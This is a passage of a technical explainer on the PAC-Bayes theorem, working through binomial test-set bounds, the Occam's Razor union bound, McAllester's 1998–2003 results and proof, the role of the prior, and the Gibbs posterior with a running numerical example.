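# The PAC-Bayes theorem and its use in certifying randomized classifiers

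## Why training error needs a correction, and how the union bound supplies one

The PAC-Bayes theorem is a result in statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules learned from examples work on new ones. It puts an upper limit on the error rate of a classifier that, for each prediction, draws its rule at random from a probability distribution over rules. The learner may choose that distribution in any way after seeing the training data. The limit depends mainly on the error rate on the training data and on a penalty that grows as the chosen distribution moves away from another one fixed before the data came in. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions, which resemble the prior and posterior of Bayesian statistics, although the theorem does not depend on Bayes' rule. *User-friendly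 Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) dates the first such results to 1997 and 1998. Researchers now use later versions to compute error guarantees for neural networks and language models.

The theorem grew out of a simpler argument about single classifiers, and most of its parts are already present there.

### The learning problem

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of two labels. The input might be today's air pressure and cloud cover, and the label "rain" or "no rain". An example is an input together with its correct label. The theory assumes that all examples, including future ones, come independently from a fixed, unknown distribution D. The true error of a classifier is the probability that it errs on a new example from D. Its training error is the fraction of the m training examples that it gets wrong. The learner wants to know the true error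 but can compute only the training error.

The model assumes little else. D can be any distribution, including one where the same input can have either label. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in this model, and every guarantee below depends on it. No bound in this family covers training and test data that come from different sources, as when a language model is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter, an example from Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

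The running example has m = 1,000 training examples and a million candidate classifiers. Of these classifiers, 10,000 make exactly 50 errors on the training examples, a training error of 5%. The learner picks one of the 10,000, and we want an upper bound on that classifier's true error. The bound may fail with probability at most δ = 0.05 over the draw of the training examples.

The chosen classifier's true error may be well above 5%, because the learner looked at the training errors before picking it. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by having each candidate shoot once and taking the one with the best shot. If many of the candidates are poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky. Similarly, suppose that all million classifiers have a true error of 9% and make their mistakes independently of one another. Each has a probability of only about 1.2 in a million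 of making 50 or fewer errors on 1,000 examples, but the chance that at least one of the million does so is about 71%. That classifier would have a training error of 5% or less, but its expected error on fresh examples would still be 9%.

If the set of candidates is rich enough, the training error carries no information about the true error. Seldin imagines 2n students and a learner who must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The candidates are all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the students, and the learner sees n students. Some candidate fits all n perfectly. The learner can only guess for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least about 1/4.

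### A classifier fixed in advance

Things are much simpler if the classifier was fixed before anyone drew the examples, for instance because the learner trained it on other data. Call its true error p. Each example is then a coin flip that comes up "error" with probability p, and the number of errors K among m examples follows the binomial distribution. The probability of k errors or fewer is the binomial tail

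Bin(m, k, p) = the sum over j from 0 to k of C(m,j) p^j (1-p)^(m-j).

For fixed k, Bin(m, k, p) falls as p rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to make k or fewer errors. After observing k errors, one can therefore find the largest p for which Bin(m, k, p) is at least δ. This value is called the binomial tail inversion. By Langford's test-set bound, the true error is at most this value with probability at least 1-δ.

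The bound fails exactly when K is so low that Bin(m, K, p) < δ at the true error p. Let k* be the largest such count. The bound therefore fails with probability Bin(m, k*, p), which is less than δ. For 50 errors in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the inversion gives an upper bound of about 6.3%. If the true error were higher, the probability of 50 or fewer errors would be below 5%.

Langford recommends this binomial calculation over the common practice of computing a mean and variance and assuming a Gaussian distribution, which goes wrong when classifiers are accurate. If a classifier makes no errors on the test examples, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the true error were known to be exactly zero. The binomial calculation instead gives an upper bound on the true error of at most ln(1/δ)/m, which is 0.3% for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

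### The Chernoff form

The binomial tail has no convenient formula, and later proofs need one. The Chernoff bound supplies it. Take any λ > 0. The event "K is at most k" is the same as the event "e^(-λK) is at least e^(-λk)". Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, gives

Bin(m, k, p) ≤ e^(λk) × (mean of e^(-λK)) = e^(λk) (1 - p + p e^(-λ))^m.

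The last step uses independence: the mean of a product over m independent examples is the product of m means. Now choose the λ that makes the right side smallest. Write q = k/m for the observed error rate, with q < p. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^λ = p(1-q)/(q(1-p)), and substituting this back leaves

Bin(m, k, p) ≤ e^(-m kl(q||p)), where kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1-q) ln((1-q)/(1-p)).

The binary kl, written kl(q||p), measures how poorly a true error rate of p fits an observed error rate of q. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, since kl(0.05||0.10) is 0.0167 and kl(0.10||0.05) is 0.0207.

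If kl(q||p) is larger than ln(1/δ)/m while q lies below p, then the binomial tail at the observed count is below δ, and that happens with probability less than δ, as before. So with probability at least 1-δ,

kl(training error||true error) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m,

reading "training error" here as the error rate on the m examples that test the fixed classifier, and counting the left side as zero when the true error is the smaller of the two.

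This bounds the true error only implicitly. The explicit bound is the largest p for which kl(q||p) is at most the right-hand side, and finding it is called kl inversion. Since kl(q||p) increases as p moves up from q, a computer can find this p by bisection. In the example, the right-hand side is ln(20)/1000 = 0.0030. The binary kl is 0.0009 at p = 0.06 and 0.0034 at p = 0.07, so the bound lies between them. It is 0.0028 at 0.068 and 0.0031 at 0.069, which narrows the range further. The bound is 0.0687, or about 6.9%, compared with 6.3% from the exact tail.

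A cruder step gives a formula one can read at a glance. Hold p fixed and look at kl(q||p) as a function of q. At q = p both its value and its slope are zero, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1-q)), which is never less than 4. Hence kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p-q)², an inequality that goes by the name of Pinsker, and

true error ≤ training error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

This gives 8.9% for the example. The bound is loose because it replaces 1/(q(1-q)) with 4, which is accurate near q = 1/2 but poor near zero; at q = 0.05 the actual value is about 21. Seldin also gives an intermediate bound, true error ≤ q + √(2qε) + 2ε with ε = ln(1/δ)/m, which is tighter for small q and gives 7.3% here.

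The test-set bound doesn't help a learner who has only 1,000 examples and wants to use them all for choosing a classifier. Langford notes that for some natural combinations of algorithm and problem, training on the held-out examples too would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0. The test-set bound is also invalid for a classifier selected on the same examples. In the example of the million independent classifiers with true error 9%, the learner would pick the one with the fewest errors and almost always report an upper bound well under 9%, although the bound is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time.

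### Splitting δ among the candidates

The correction uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds whether or not the events are independent.

Before seeing the examples, give every candidate classifier c a weight P(c) ≥ 0, with the weights summing to 1. Apply the test-set bound to each c separately, with failure probability δP(c) in place of δ. By the union bound, the probability that any of these bounds fails is at most the sum of the δP(c), which is δ. So with probability at least 1-δ the bounds hold for all candidates at once, including whichever one the learner picks, by whatever method. If P(c) = 0, the bound for c is 1, which is always true.

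This is the Occam's Razor bound. In its Chernoff form it reads: with probability at least 1-δ, for every c,

kl(training error of c||true error of c) ≤ (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

Rougher versions of this bound go back to Blumer and colleagues in 1987. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, call it the first and tightest of the bounds that use the same data for learning and certifying.

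In the running example, each of the million candidates gets weight one in a million, so the test-set bound must hold with failure probability 0.05/1,000,000 for each. The numerator becomes ln(1,000,000) + ln(20) = 13.8 + 3.0 = 16.8, the budget is 0.0168, and kl inversion gives 10.0%. Choosing among a million classifiers after seeing the data therefore raises the certificate from 6.9% to 10.0%. This increase seems modest because the numerator grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from a million to a trillion would add only another 13.8.

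| Way of computing the limit | Fixed classifier, 50 errors on 1,000 fresh examples | One of a million, 50 errors on the 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial tail | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Chernoff form with kl inversion | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Small-error form | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| Square-root form | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The weights need not be equal. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" and P as a way of dividing it. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the learner gives a favourite classifier half of the weight and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. If the favourite makes 50 errors, its limit falls from 10.0% to 7.1%, which is hardly worse than for a classifier fixed in advance. If the learner instead picks another candidate with 50 errors, the limit rises only from 10.0% to 10.1%.

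Uneven weights also allow an infinite list of candidates. Seldin's example is binary decision trees of unlimited depth, where there are 2^(2^d) trees of depth d. If the trees of depth d equally share a total weight of 1/2^(d+1), the weights sum to 1 over all depths, and the penalty ln(1/P(c)) for a tree of depth d is (2^d + d + 1) ln 2. With 50 errors in 1,000, a tree of depth 5 has a limit of about 12%. At depth 10 the penalty is 717 and the limit is 61%, which is vacuous because a coin flip is wrong only 50% of the time.

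P is called the "prior", but it is a device in a proof and need not express anyone's belief. McAllester, who proved the first theorem of the full PAC-Bayes type, assumes no relation between P and the distribution of the data. A poorly chosen P still gives a valid, though loose, bound. But P must not depend on the certifying examples, because the test-set bound for c holds at level δP(c) only if that level is fixed independently of them. A learner who put all the weight on the winner afterwards would get the false 6.9% again.

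The razor in the name can mislead in a similar way. Weights can be based on description length, with a code of b bits giving weight 2^(-b), as in recent certificates for single large networks. Simpler classifiers then have smaller penalties, but this is not evidence that simple rules tend to be true, since the bound also allows giving the large weights to complicated rules. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the theory supports a preference for simpler classes of rules because they come with better guarantees. Those guarantees are relative to the class, so the preference still has to be checked against prior knowledge of the problem.

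Langford tested the Occam's Razor bound on decision trees learned from standard data sets, with weights based on the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made. He compared it with a test-set bound that held out 20% of the data. The Occam's Razor bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets and was never vacuous, unlike many other bounds of the time, as Langford notes. Recent papers still use this approach. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) combines Langford's test-set bound with a union bound to certify compressed models, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes a certificate for finite classes alongside newer certificates.

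### Can the penalty be smaller?

The union bound adds the probabilities of bad events as if they never overlapped, but this does not always make it loose. Langford constructed a learning problem on which the Occam's Razor bound fails with nearly the maximum probability its guarantee permits.

The construction starts from the weights P(c) over n classifiers, the sample size m, the failure probability δ and a target number of errors k. The label Y is a fair coin flip. The input has n bits, one for each classifier, and each classifier predicts by copying its bit. Given Y, the bit for classifier c is wrong, independently of the others, with probability equal to the binomial tail inversion for k errors at level δP(c), so this probability is the true error of c. By the definition of the inversion, c makes k or fewer errors on the sample with probability exactly δP(c), and when it does, its true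 error is at least as large as its bound.

Because the classifiers err independently, the chance that no limit fails is the product of the factors 1-δP(c). The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 minus that product, which is at least δ-δ². For δ = 0.05 that is 0.0475, compared with the 0.05 that the theorem permits. If the million classifiers in the running example also err independently, each with a true error of 9.6%, then each is expected to make 96 training errors, but with probability 4.9% at least one makes k = 50 or fewer. A valid formula that uses only m, δ, P(c) and the error count therefore can't give a limit noticeably below 9.6% for a classifier with 50 training errors, because that limit would be false too often on this problem.

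Langford points to the opposite extreme from independent classifiers, where all the classifiers are the same function. Choosing among them then makes no difference, so the test-set bound applies and the limit is 6.3% instead of 9.6%. Real collections of classifiers lie somewhere between a million independent guessers and a million copies of one function. The Occam's Razor bound also ignores how many classifiers reach a given number of errors. In the running example, 10,000 candidates reached 50 errors, but the limit for each would be the same 10.0% if only one had.

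### Classifiers with continuous parameters

The argument fails for most classifiers in practical use. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a real-valued weight, adds up the results and predicts according to the sign of the sum. A neural network has many more weights. Let P be a normal distribution over the weights. The probability that a draw from P exactly equals the learned weights is zero, so P(c) = 0, ln(1/P(c)) is infinite, and the limit on the true error is 1. Any other density gives the same result, because it also assigns probability zero to every single point.

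Rounding a neural network's weights makes the class finite. If a network has a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks. Giving them all equal prior probability makes the penalty about 22 million, which is far too large for a useful bound with 1,000 examples or even a million. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the class can label a finite sample. PAC-Bayes bounds keep the prior but replace the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers, because a continuous prior can give positive probability to a region of classifiers but not to a single one.

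As before, the prior P is a distribution over classifiers that does not depend on the certifying data. The posterior Q is any distribution over classifiers that the learner chooses after seeing the data, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. In the running example, P gives each candidate probability 1/1,000,000, and one possible Q gives probability 1/10,000 to each of the 10,000 candidates with 50 errors.

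The randomized classifier, also known as the Gibbs classifier, draws a new classifier from Q for every prediction. Its training error is the average training error under Q, and its true error is the average true error under Q. If Q put half its probability on a classifier with 50 errors in 1,000 training examples and half on one with 70, the randomized classifier's training error would be 6%. When Q is uniform over the 10,000 candidates, it is 5%.

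The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q||P) = the average under Q of ln(Q(c)/P(c)).

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero if Q = P and positive otherwise. If P gives two classifiers probability 1/2 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2) = 0.37. If Q puts all its probability on one classifier c, it is ln(1/P(c)), the penalty in the Occam's Razor bound. For continuous parameters, densities replace probabilities, and the divergence can be finite even when ln(1/P(c)) is infinite. For example, a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1 has a KL divergence of 4.5 from one with mean 0 and variance 1.

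The Occam's Razor bound already gives a guarantee for the randomized classifier in the running example. When the bound holds for all candidates at once, each of the 10,000 classifiers Q is spread over has a true error of at most 10.0%, and so does their average. But this calculation uses a penalty of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, which is the penalty for selecting one classifier from a million. Q is spread over one candidate in a hundred, and its KL divergence from P is ln(100) = 4.6. A bound with KL(Q||P) in place of ln(1/P(c)), valid for every Q at once, would need a new proof, because there are uncountably many posteriors and the union bound cannot cover them one by one.

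## 1997 to 2003: a bound that holds for every posterior at once

Between 1997 and 2003, researchers proved a bound that holds for every posterior at once, starting with results about regions of parameter space. In Bayesian statistics, a model's "evidence" is the probability that its prior as a whole assigns to the training data. David MacKay had conjectured that models with high evidence also do well on new data, and *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first formal link between evidence and performance on new data. Its bound, as Shawe-Taylor (2010) describes it in the slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, depends on the version space, the set of parameter settings that classify every training example correctly. The larger the sphere that fits inside the version space, the lower the bound.

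In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1998) proved a theorem for any subset U of the classifiers, including one the learner picks after looking at the data. The learner predicts by drawing classifiers from the prior restricted to U and rescaled so that its probabilities add to 1. Drawing uniformly from the 10,000 candidates with 50 errors is an example. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) describes the aim as combining an informative prior, which encodes what the learner expects of the problem, with "PAC performance guarantees over all IID settings", meaning guarantees for every distribution from which the examples are drawn independently.

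McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the theorem from posteriors that are restricted priors to any posterior. His *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003) gave the theorem in its settled form, with a shorter proof.

Distributions over classifiers were also of practical interest. Speech recognizers of the time estimated the probability of the next word from the previous two words, and "smoothed" that estimate by blending it with cruder ones based on one previous word or none. McAllester points out that this blend is an average over a huge number of models, and that picking the single best model by description length performs quite badly in comparison. Weighted mixtures of decision trees are a similar case. The 2003 theorem bounds the error of the randomized classifier, not of the averaged prediction, so it does not directly cover such averages. McAllester expected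 averaging to do even better than the randomized classifier, but left a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

### The 2003 theorem

Fix a prior P over any class of classifiers, countable or not. With probability at least 1-δ over the draw of the m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2)/(2m-1)).

For δ = 0.05, the inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously on at least 95% of samples. The learner can therefore try any number of posteriors on the training data and keep whichever it prefers, without further correction. The theorem also covers graded losses, as long as each prediction's loss is between 0 and 1.

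### The proof

Let Δ(c) be the absolute difference between the true error and the training error of a classifier c. The proof first bounds a single average of Δ over the prior, then uses it to derive a bound that holds for every posterior.

Start with a single fixed classifier. The square-root form of the Chernoff bound, applied on both sides, gives a probability of at most 2e^(-2mx²) that Δ(c) is x or more. Large gaps are so rare that even a rapidly growing function of the gap has a modest mean. McAllester takes the function e^((2m-1)Δ²) and bounds its mean by assuming the worst case, in which the tail of Δ equals the Chernoff bound everywhere. The corresponding density is 8mx e^(-2mx²), so the mean over samples is at most

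∫ 8mx e^((2m-1)x²) e^(-2mx²) dx = ∫ 8mx e^(-x²) dx = 4m,

with x running from 0 to infinity. This is the reason for the odd-looking 2m-1. With 2m in its place the two exponentials would cancel, and the integral would be infinite.

The limit 4m holds for each classifier, so it also holds on average over classifiers drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the order of averaging over samples and classifiers does not matter. For each sample, let M be the average of e^((2m-1)Δ(c)²) under P. The mean of M over samples is then at most 4m.

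Markov's inequality gives M ≤ 4m/δ with probability at least 1-δ. In the running example, 4m/δ = 80,000. Applying Markov's inequality is the only step in the proof that can fail by chance, and it does not involve Q. On every sample where M ≤ 4m/δ, the remaining algebra holds for every Q.

The algebra is the change-of-measure inequality. For any function h on the classifiers and any Q,

average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(average of e^h under P).

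To prove it, define a new distribution P_h that reweights the prior: P_h(c) = P(c)e^(h(c))/Z, where Z is the average of e^h under P. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q||P_h) = KL(Q||P) - (average of h under Q) + ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when Q = P_h. Suppose that P gives two classifiers probability 1/2 each and that h is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. Then ln Z = 1.434. If Q gives the second classifier probability 1, the average of h is 2 and the right-hand side is 0.693 + 1.434 = 2.127. If Q gives it probability 0.88, which is P_h, both sides are 1.76.

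Now take h = (2m-1)Δ². On a sample with M ≤ 4m/δ, the inequality becomes

(2m-1) × (average of Δ² under Q) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(4m/δ).

By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the average of Δ under Q is at most √((KL(Q||P) + ln(4m/δ))/(2m-1)). The true error of Q exceeds its training error by at most the average of Δ. McAllester rounds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 up to 2, which gives the theorem.

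When the posterior is uniform over a group of classifiers, the change of measure can be shown without the general inequality. M is an average over a million candidates and is at most 80,000. The 10,000 candidates with 50 errors make up 1% of the million, so even if the others contributed nothing, the average over these 10,000 would be at most 100 times as large, or 8 million. Its logarithm is 15.9, and √(15.9/1999) = 0.089. The randomized classifier's true error is therefore at most 8.9 percentage points above its training error of 5%. Using 2 in place of ln 4 raises this to 9.1 points.

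The inequality was not new. Alquier traces it to an exercise in Kullback's 1959 book for finite sets, and to Donsker and Varadhan (1976) for the general case. McAllester derived it as a constrained maximization, finding the largest possible posterior average of Δ² when the prior average of the exponential is at most K. The 1999 proof had maximized the average of Δ itself, which led to a clumsier bound and an extra step to simplify it. McAllester credits Robert Schapire with the idea of maximizing the average of Δ² instead.

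### What the KL term measures

When the posterior puts all its mass on a single classifier c, the KL divergence equals the union-bound penalty ln(1/P(c)). For large m, the theorem is then essentially the same as the square-root form of the Occam's Razor bound.

If Q is the prior restricted to a subset U, then Q(c)/P(c) equals 1/P(U) for every classifier c in U, where P(U) is the total prior probability of the subset. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under Q, so it equals ln(1/P(U)). The penalty therefore depends on the subset's prior probability, not on how many classifiers it contains. A learner that keeps the best 1% of a million candidates has the same KL divergence, ln 100 ≈ 4.6, as one that keeps the best 1% of a continuum.

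For general Q over a countable class, one can split the KL divergence into two parts:

KL(Q||P) = average under Q of ln(1/P(c)) - average under Q of ln(1/Q(c)).

The first part is the average penalty for selecting a single classifier. The second is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out Q is. In the running example, the parts are 13.8 and 9.2. Spreading Q evenly over 10,000 equally good classifiers, instead of selecting one, reduces the penalty by ln(10,000) = 9.2.

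Despite this, the theorem gives a worse bound than the union bound did. The sum in the numerator is 4.6 + 3.0 + 6.9 + 2 = 16.5, so the bound is 5% + √(16.5/1999) = 14.1%, compared with 10.0%. Most of the difference arises because the 10.0% came from kl inversion, while the theorem uses a square root. In its own square-root form, the Occam's Razor bound gives 14.2%, only 0.1 points worse than the theorem. The theorem's advantage is small because the terms ln m + 2 = 8.9, which the union bound does not need, cancel nearly all of the 9.2 that the spread of Q saved. With a million candidates and m = 1,000, the good group must contain about 7,500 classifiers before the theorem improves on the square-root union bound. If half of the million candidates had 50 errors, the theorem would give 12.9%, while the Occam's Razor bound would still give 14.2%. McAllester accordingly expected gains on countable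 classes when the posterior is spread over exponentially many models with similar training errors, as in mixtures of decision trees.

For continuous classes the gain needs no such qualification, because there the union bound gives nothing. Suppose that a classifier has one real-valued weight, the prior on it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

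KL(Q||P) = μ²/2 + s²/2 - 1/2 + ln(1/s).

For μ = 3 and s = 1, the KL divergence is 4.5. If the randomized classifier had a training error of 5% on 1,000 examples, the bound would again be 14.1%, even though the class is uncountable. Narrowing the posterior increases the divergence to 6.3 at s = 0.1 and 10.9 at s = 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in s adds 2.3, so a posterior concentrated on a single exact weight has an infinite penalty.

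When both distributions treat the weights as independent, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for each weight. A million weights, each with a posterior centred on the prior's mean but ten times narrower, give a KL divergence of 1.8 million. A wider posterior would reduce the divergence, but its width is limited by how far the weights can move before the training error rises. Alquier notes that flatter minima, which are weight settings surrounded by a large region of low error, therefore give tighter bounds.

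The KL divergence depends on the ratio between the posterior and the prior, not on how complicated the classifiers are. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that applying the same invertible transformation to both distributions leaves it unchanged. If the inputs arrive in different units and every weight changes by a factor of 100, both normal distributions rescale together and the bound stays the same. Even scrambling the parameters so that simple settings represent complicated classifiers leaves the divergence unchanged, as long as the prior and posterior are scrambled in the same way.

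The bound is also vacuous if the posterior Q gives positive probability to a set of classifiers to which the prior P gave probability zero, because the KL divergence is then infinite. Seeger (2002) states this convention in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. A prior that excludes some classifiers therefore rules out certifying them later, however well they do on the data.

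### Why the prior must come first

A learner who could choose P after seeing the sample would set P = Q and make the KL divergence zero. Suppose that the labels are fair coin flips, so every classifier has a true error of 50%, and that there are so many possible inputs that none occurs twice. After seeing the 1,000 examples, the learner builds a classifier that looks up the label of each training input and answers "no rain" for every other input. Its training error is zero. The learner then puts all the probability on this classifier in both the prior and the posterior. The formula gives a bound of √(11.9/1999) = 7.7%, but the true error is 50%. The bound would fail like this on every sample, though the theorem allows it to fail on at most 5% of them.

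A prior for the same problem that doesn't depend on the training labels might label each possible input by a coin flip. The posterior that keeps only the classifiers that fit all 1,000 training labels is this prior restricted to a subset of probability 2^(-1000). Its KL divergence from the prior is 1,000 ln 2 = 693, which gives a valid but useless bound of 59% on the error rate.

The proof fails where it exchanges the two averages. For a classifier fixed in advance, e^((2m-1)Δ²) has a mean of at most 4m = 4,000 over samples. The memorizing classifier changes with the sample and always has Δ = 0.5, so the quantity is e^(1999 × 0.25), about 10^217. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) shows that the usual proofs need a fixed prior, a bounded loss and independent examples to bound this average of an exponential, while the change-of-measure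 step needs none of them. So the prior can in principle depend on the data, if the exponential average can be bounded by other means.

The posterior Q may depend on the sample, because it enters the proof only after Markov's inequality is applied. Rivasplata and colleagues prefer to write the posterior explicitly as a function of the sample, since the usual phrase "for all Q" makes it easy to miss that the learner's Q comes from the data.

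The only restriction on the prior P is that it cannot depend on the certifying sample. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) stresses that P may depend on the distribution the data come from. A learner who knew that distribution could place the prior where good posteriors will lie. Without that knowledge, the learner can still base the prior on an older data set, on theory, or, as later work does, on a part of the data not used to compute the certificate.

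### A prior that need not be right

Bayesian inference treats the prior as a statement about the world. The learner starts with probabilities for the hypotheses, multiplies each by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescales to get the posterior. In *Bayesian Classifiers are Large Margin Hyperplanes in a Hilbert Space*, Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and Sykacek note that predictions averaged over the posterior have the smallest possible expected test error, provided that the prior is correct and the computation is exact. The guarantee no longer holds if the prior is wrong, and McAllester cites experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when their assumptions failed.

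The PAC-Bayes theorem, like the Occam's Razor bound, holds for any prior. The table shows the bound for a randomized classifier with 5% training error on 1,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, when the posterior is the prior restricted to some subset.

| Prior probability of the subset | KL(Q\|\|P) | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 14.1% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 16.3% |
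| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 19.1% |

The bound reaches 50% only when the subset's prior probability falls to about 10^(-171). This corresponds to a KL divergence of 393, which posteriors over many parameters easily reach. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) observes that the KL term often dominates the bound in practice, and that keeping it small essentially requires the prior to predict the posterior.

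The meaning of the 95% also differs. A Bayesian's 95% probability that the true error is below some value is conditional on the observed sample and assumes that the model is right. The theorem's 95% applies to the procedure across repeated draws of the sample, at most 5% of which would yield a false certificate. It does not give the probability that a particular certificate is false.

Suppose a Bayesian model assumes that the labels follow one known classifier, except for a random 5% that are flipped. If that classifier gets 300 of 1,000 training examples wrong, the model still predicts a 5% error rate because it includes no other hypothesis. With all prior and posterior probability on that classifier, the PAC-Bayes bound is 30% + 7.7% = 37.7%, because it is calculated from the observed errors and not from the assumed noise rate.

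Seeger uses both kinds of assumption. He constructs a classifier using the Bayesian assumption that the model captures what is known about the problem, then certifies it using only the PAC assumption that the data are an independent sample from an unknown distribution. The bound is small if the data fit the model, and otherwise large and usually trivial.

### The posterior that minimizes the bound

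Since the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, the learner can look for the one with the lowest bound. Concentrating probability on classifiers with few training errors raises the KL term, while staying close to the prior leaves the training error high. The posterior that best balances the two has a simple form, which follows from the change-of-measure inequality.

First consider an easier problem, in which the KL divergence enters linearly. For a fixed β > 0, the learner wants to minimize

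training error of Q + KL(Q||P)/β.

This is the same as maximizing the average under Q of -β × training error, minus KL(Q||P). With h(c) = -β × (training error of c), the change-of-measure inequality says that this difference is at most ln Z, and that Q reaches the maximum when

Q(c) = P(c) e^(-β × training error of c)/Z.

This is the Gibbs posterior. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature, with energy in place of training error. At β = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the classifiers with the fewest errors. Alquier uses it with a bound by Catoni (2003) in which the KL term is linear, so the Gibbs posterior minimizes that bound exactly.

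McAllester's bound has a square root, but one can write a square root as a minimum over linear expressions. For any positive A and γ,

√(A/γ) = the minimum over β > 0 of A/β + β/(4γ),

and the minimum lies at β = 2√(γA). Put γ = 2m-1 and A = KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2. For each β, the best Q is then the Gibbs posterior, so the best Q overall must be a Gibbs posterior too, with

β = 2√((2m-1)(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2)).

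McAllester reached the same result for finite classes by setting the derivatives of the bound to zero. The result reduces the search over all distributions to a search over one number, β. This search can still be hard, because β appears on both sides of the equation (Q depends on it), and McAllester warns that several values of β can satisfy the equation without giving the lowest bound.

In the running example, suppose that the other 990,000 candidates make 100 errors each. At β = 363, the value the formula gives for the uniform posterior on the 10,000, a candidate with 50 fewer errors gets about 80 million times as much weight, so the Gibbs posterior is practically uniform over the 10,000 and the bound stays at 14.1%.

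Now suppose the others make 60 errors each. The best β is about 314, which gives a candidate with 50 errors 23 times the weight of one with 60. But there are 99 times as many candidates with 60 errors, so the Gibbs posterior gives the better group a total probability of only 19%. The Gibbs posterior's bound is 13.65%, compared with 13.71% for using the prior itself as the posterior and 14.09% for concentrating on the best 10,000. On a sample of this size, a KL divergence of 4.6 raises the bound more than cutting training error from 6% to 5% lowers it.

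Bayes' rule can penalize the same errors much more heavily. If the model assumes that each label is wrong with probability 5%, every additional training error divides a classifier's weight by 0.95/0.05 = 19, compared with only 1.4 in the posterior that minimizes the bound. Under Bayes' rule, ten additional errors therefore divide the weight by about six trillion. The Bayesian posterior is also a Gibbs posterior, with β = 1,000 × ln 19, or about 2,900. Its β grows in proportion to m, while in McAllester's formula β grows roughly as the square root of m. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes as a bridge between the two traditions, in which posterior-like distributions come from optimizing a bound rather than from Bayes' rule.

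Earlier work on online learning, where an algorithm predicts one example at a time and reweights its experts after each mistake, used the same exponential weights. In that setting, the learner needs a suitable β before the data arrive. With a bound that covers every posterior, the learner can choose β after computing the training errors.

McAllester also asked how much a simpler posterior would worsen the bound. His answer applies to classes with real-valued parameters and a loss that varies continuously with them, which excludes the plain count of errors. The simpler posterior is the prior restricted to classifiers whose training loss lies in a band of width 1/m, at a well-chosen level. Under mild conditions, its bound exceeds the lowest possible one by at most 1/m, plus the effect of one more ln m in the numerator. The 1998 theorem already covered priors restricted to a subset, so for such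 losses it had already covered posteriors that were close to the best.

With many parameters, the Gibbs posterior can be complicated and hard to sample from. A common alternative, which Alquier works through for normal priors, is to consider only normal posteriors and adjust their means and variances to minimize the bound. The certificate remains valid because the theorem covers those posteriors too, and a poor optimization only makes it looser.

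## 2001 to 2004: the binomial sum and the modern form of the theorem

In the running example, McAllester's theorem gave a bound of 14.1%, while the union bound with kl inversion gave 10.0%. The first bound is higher mainly because the theorem uses a square root instead of the binary kl.

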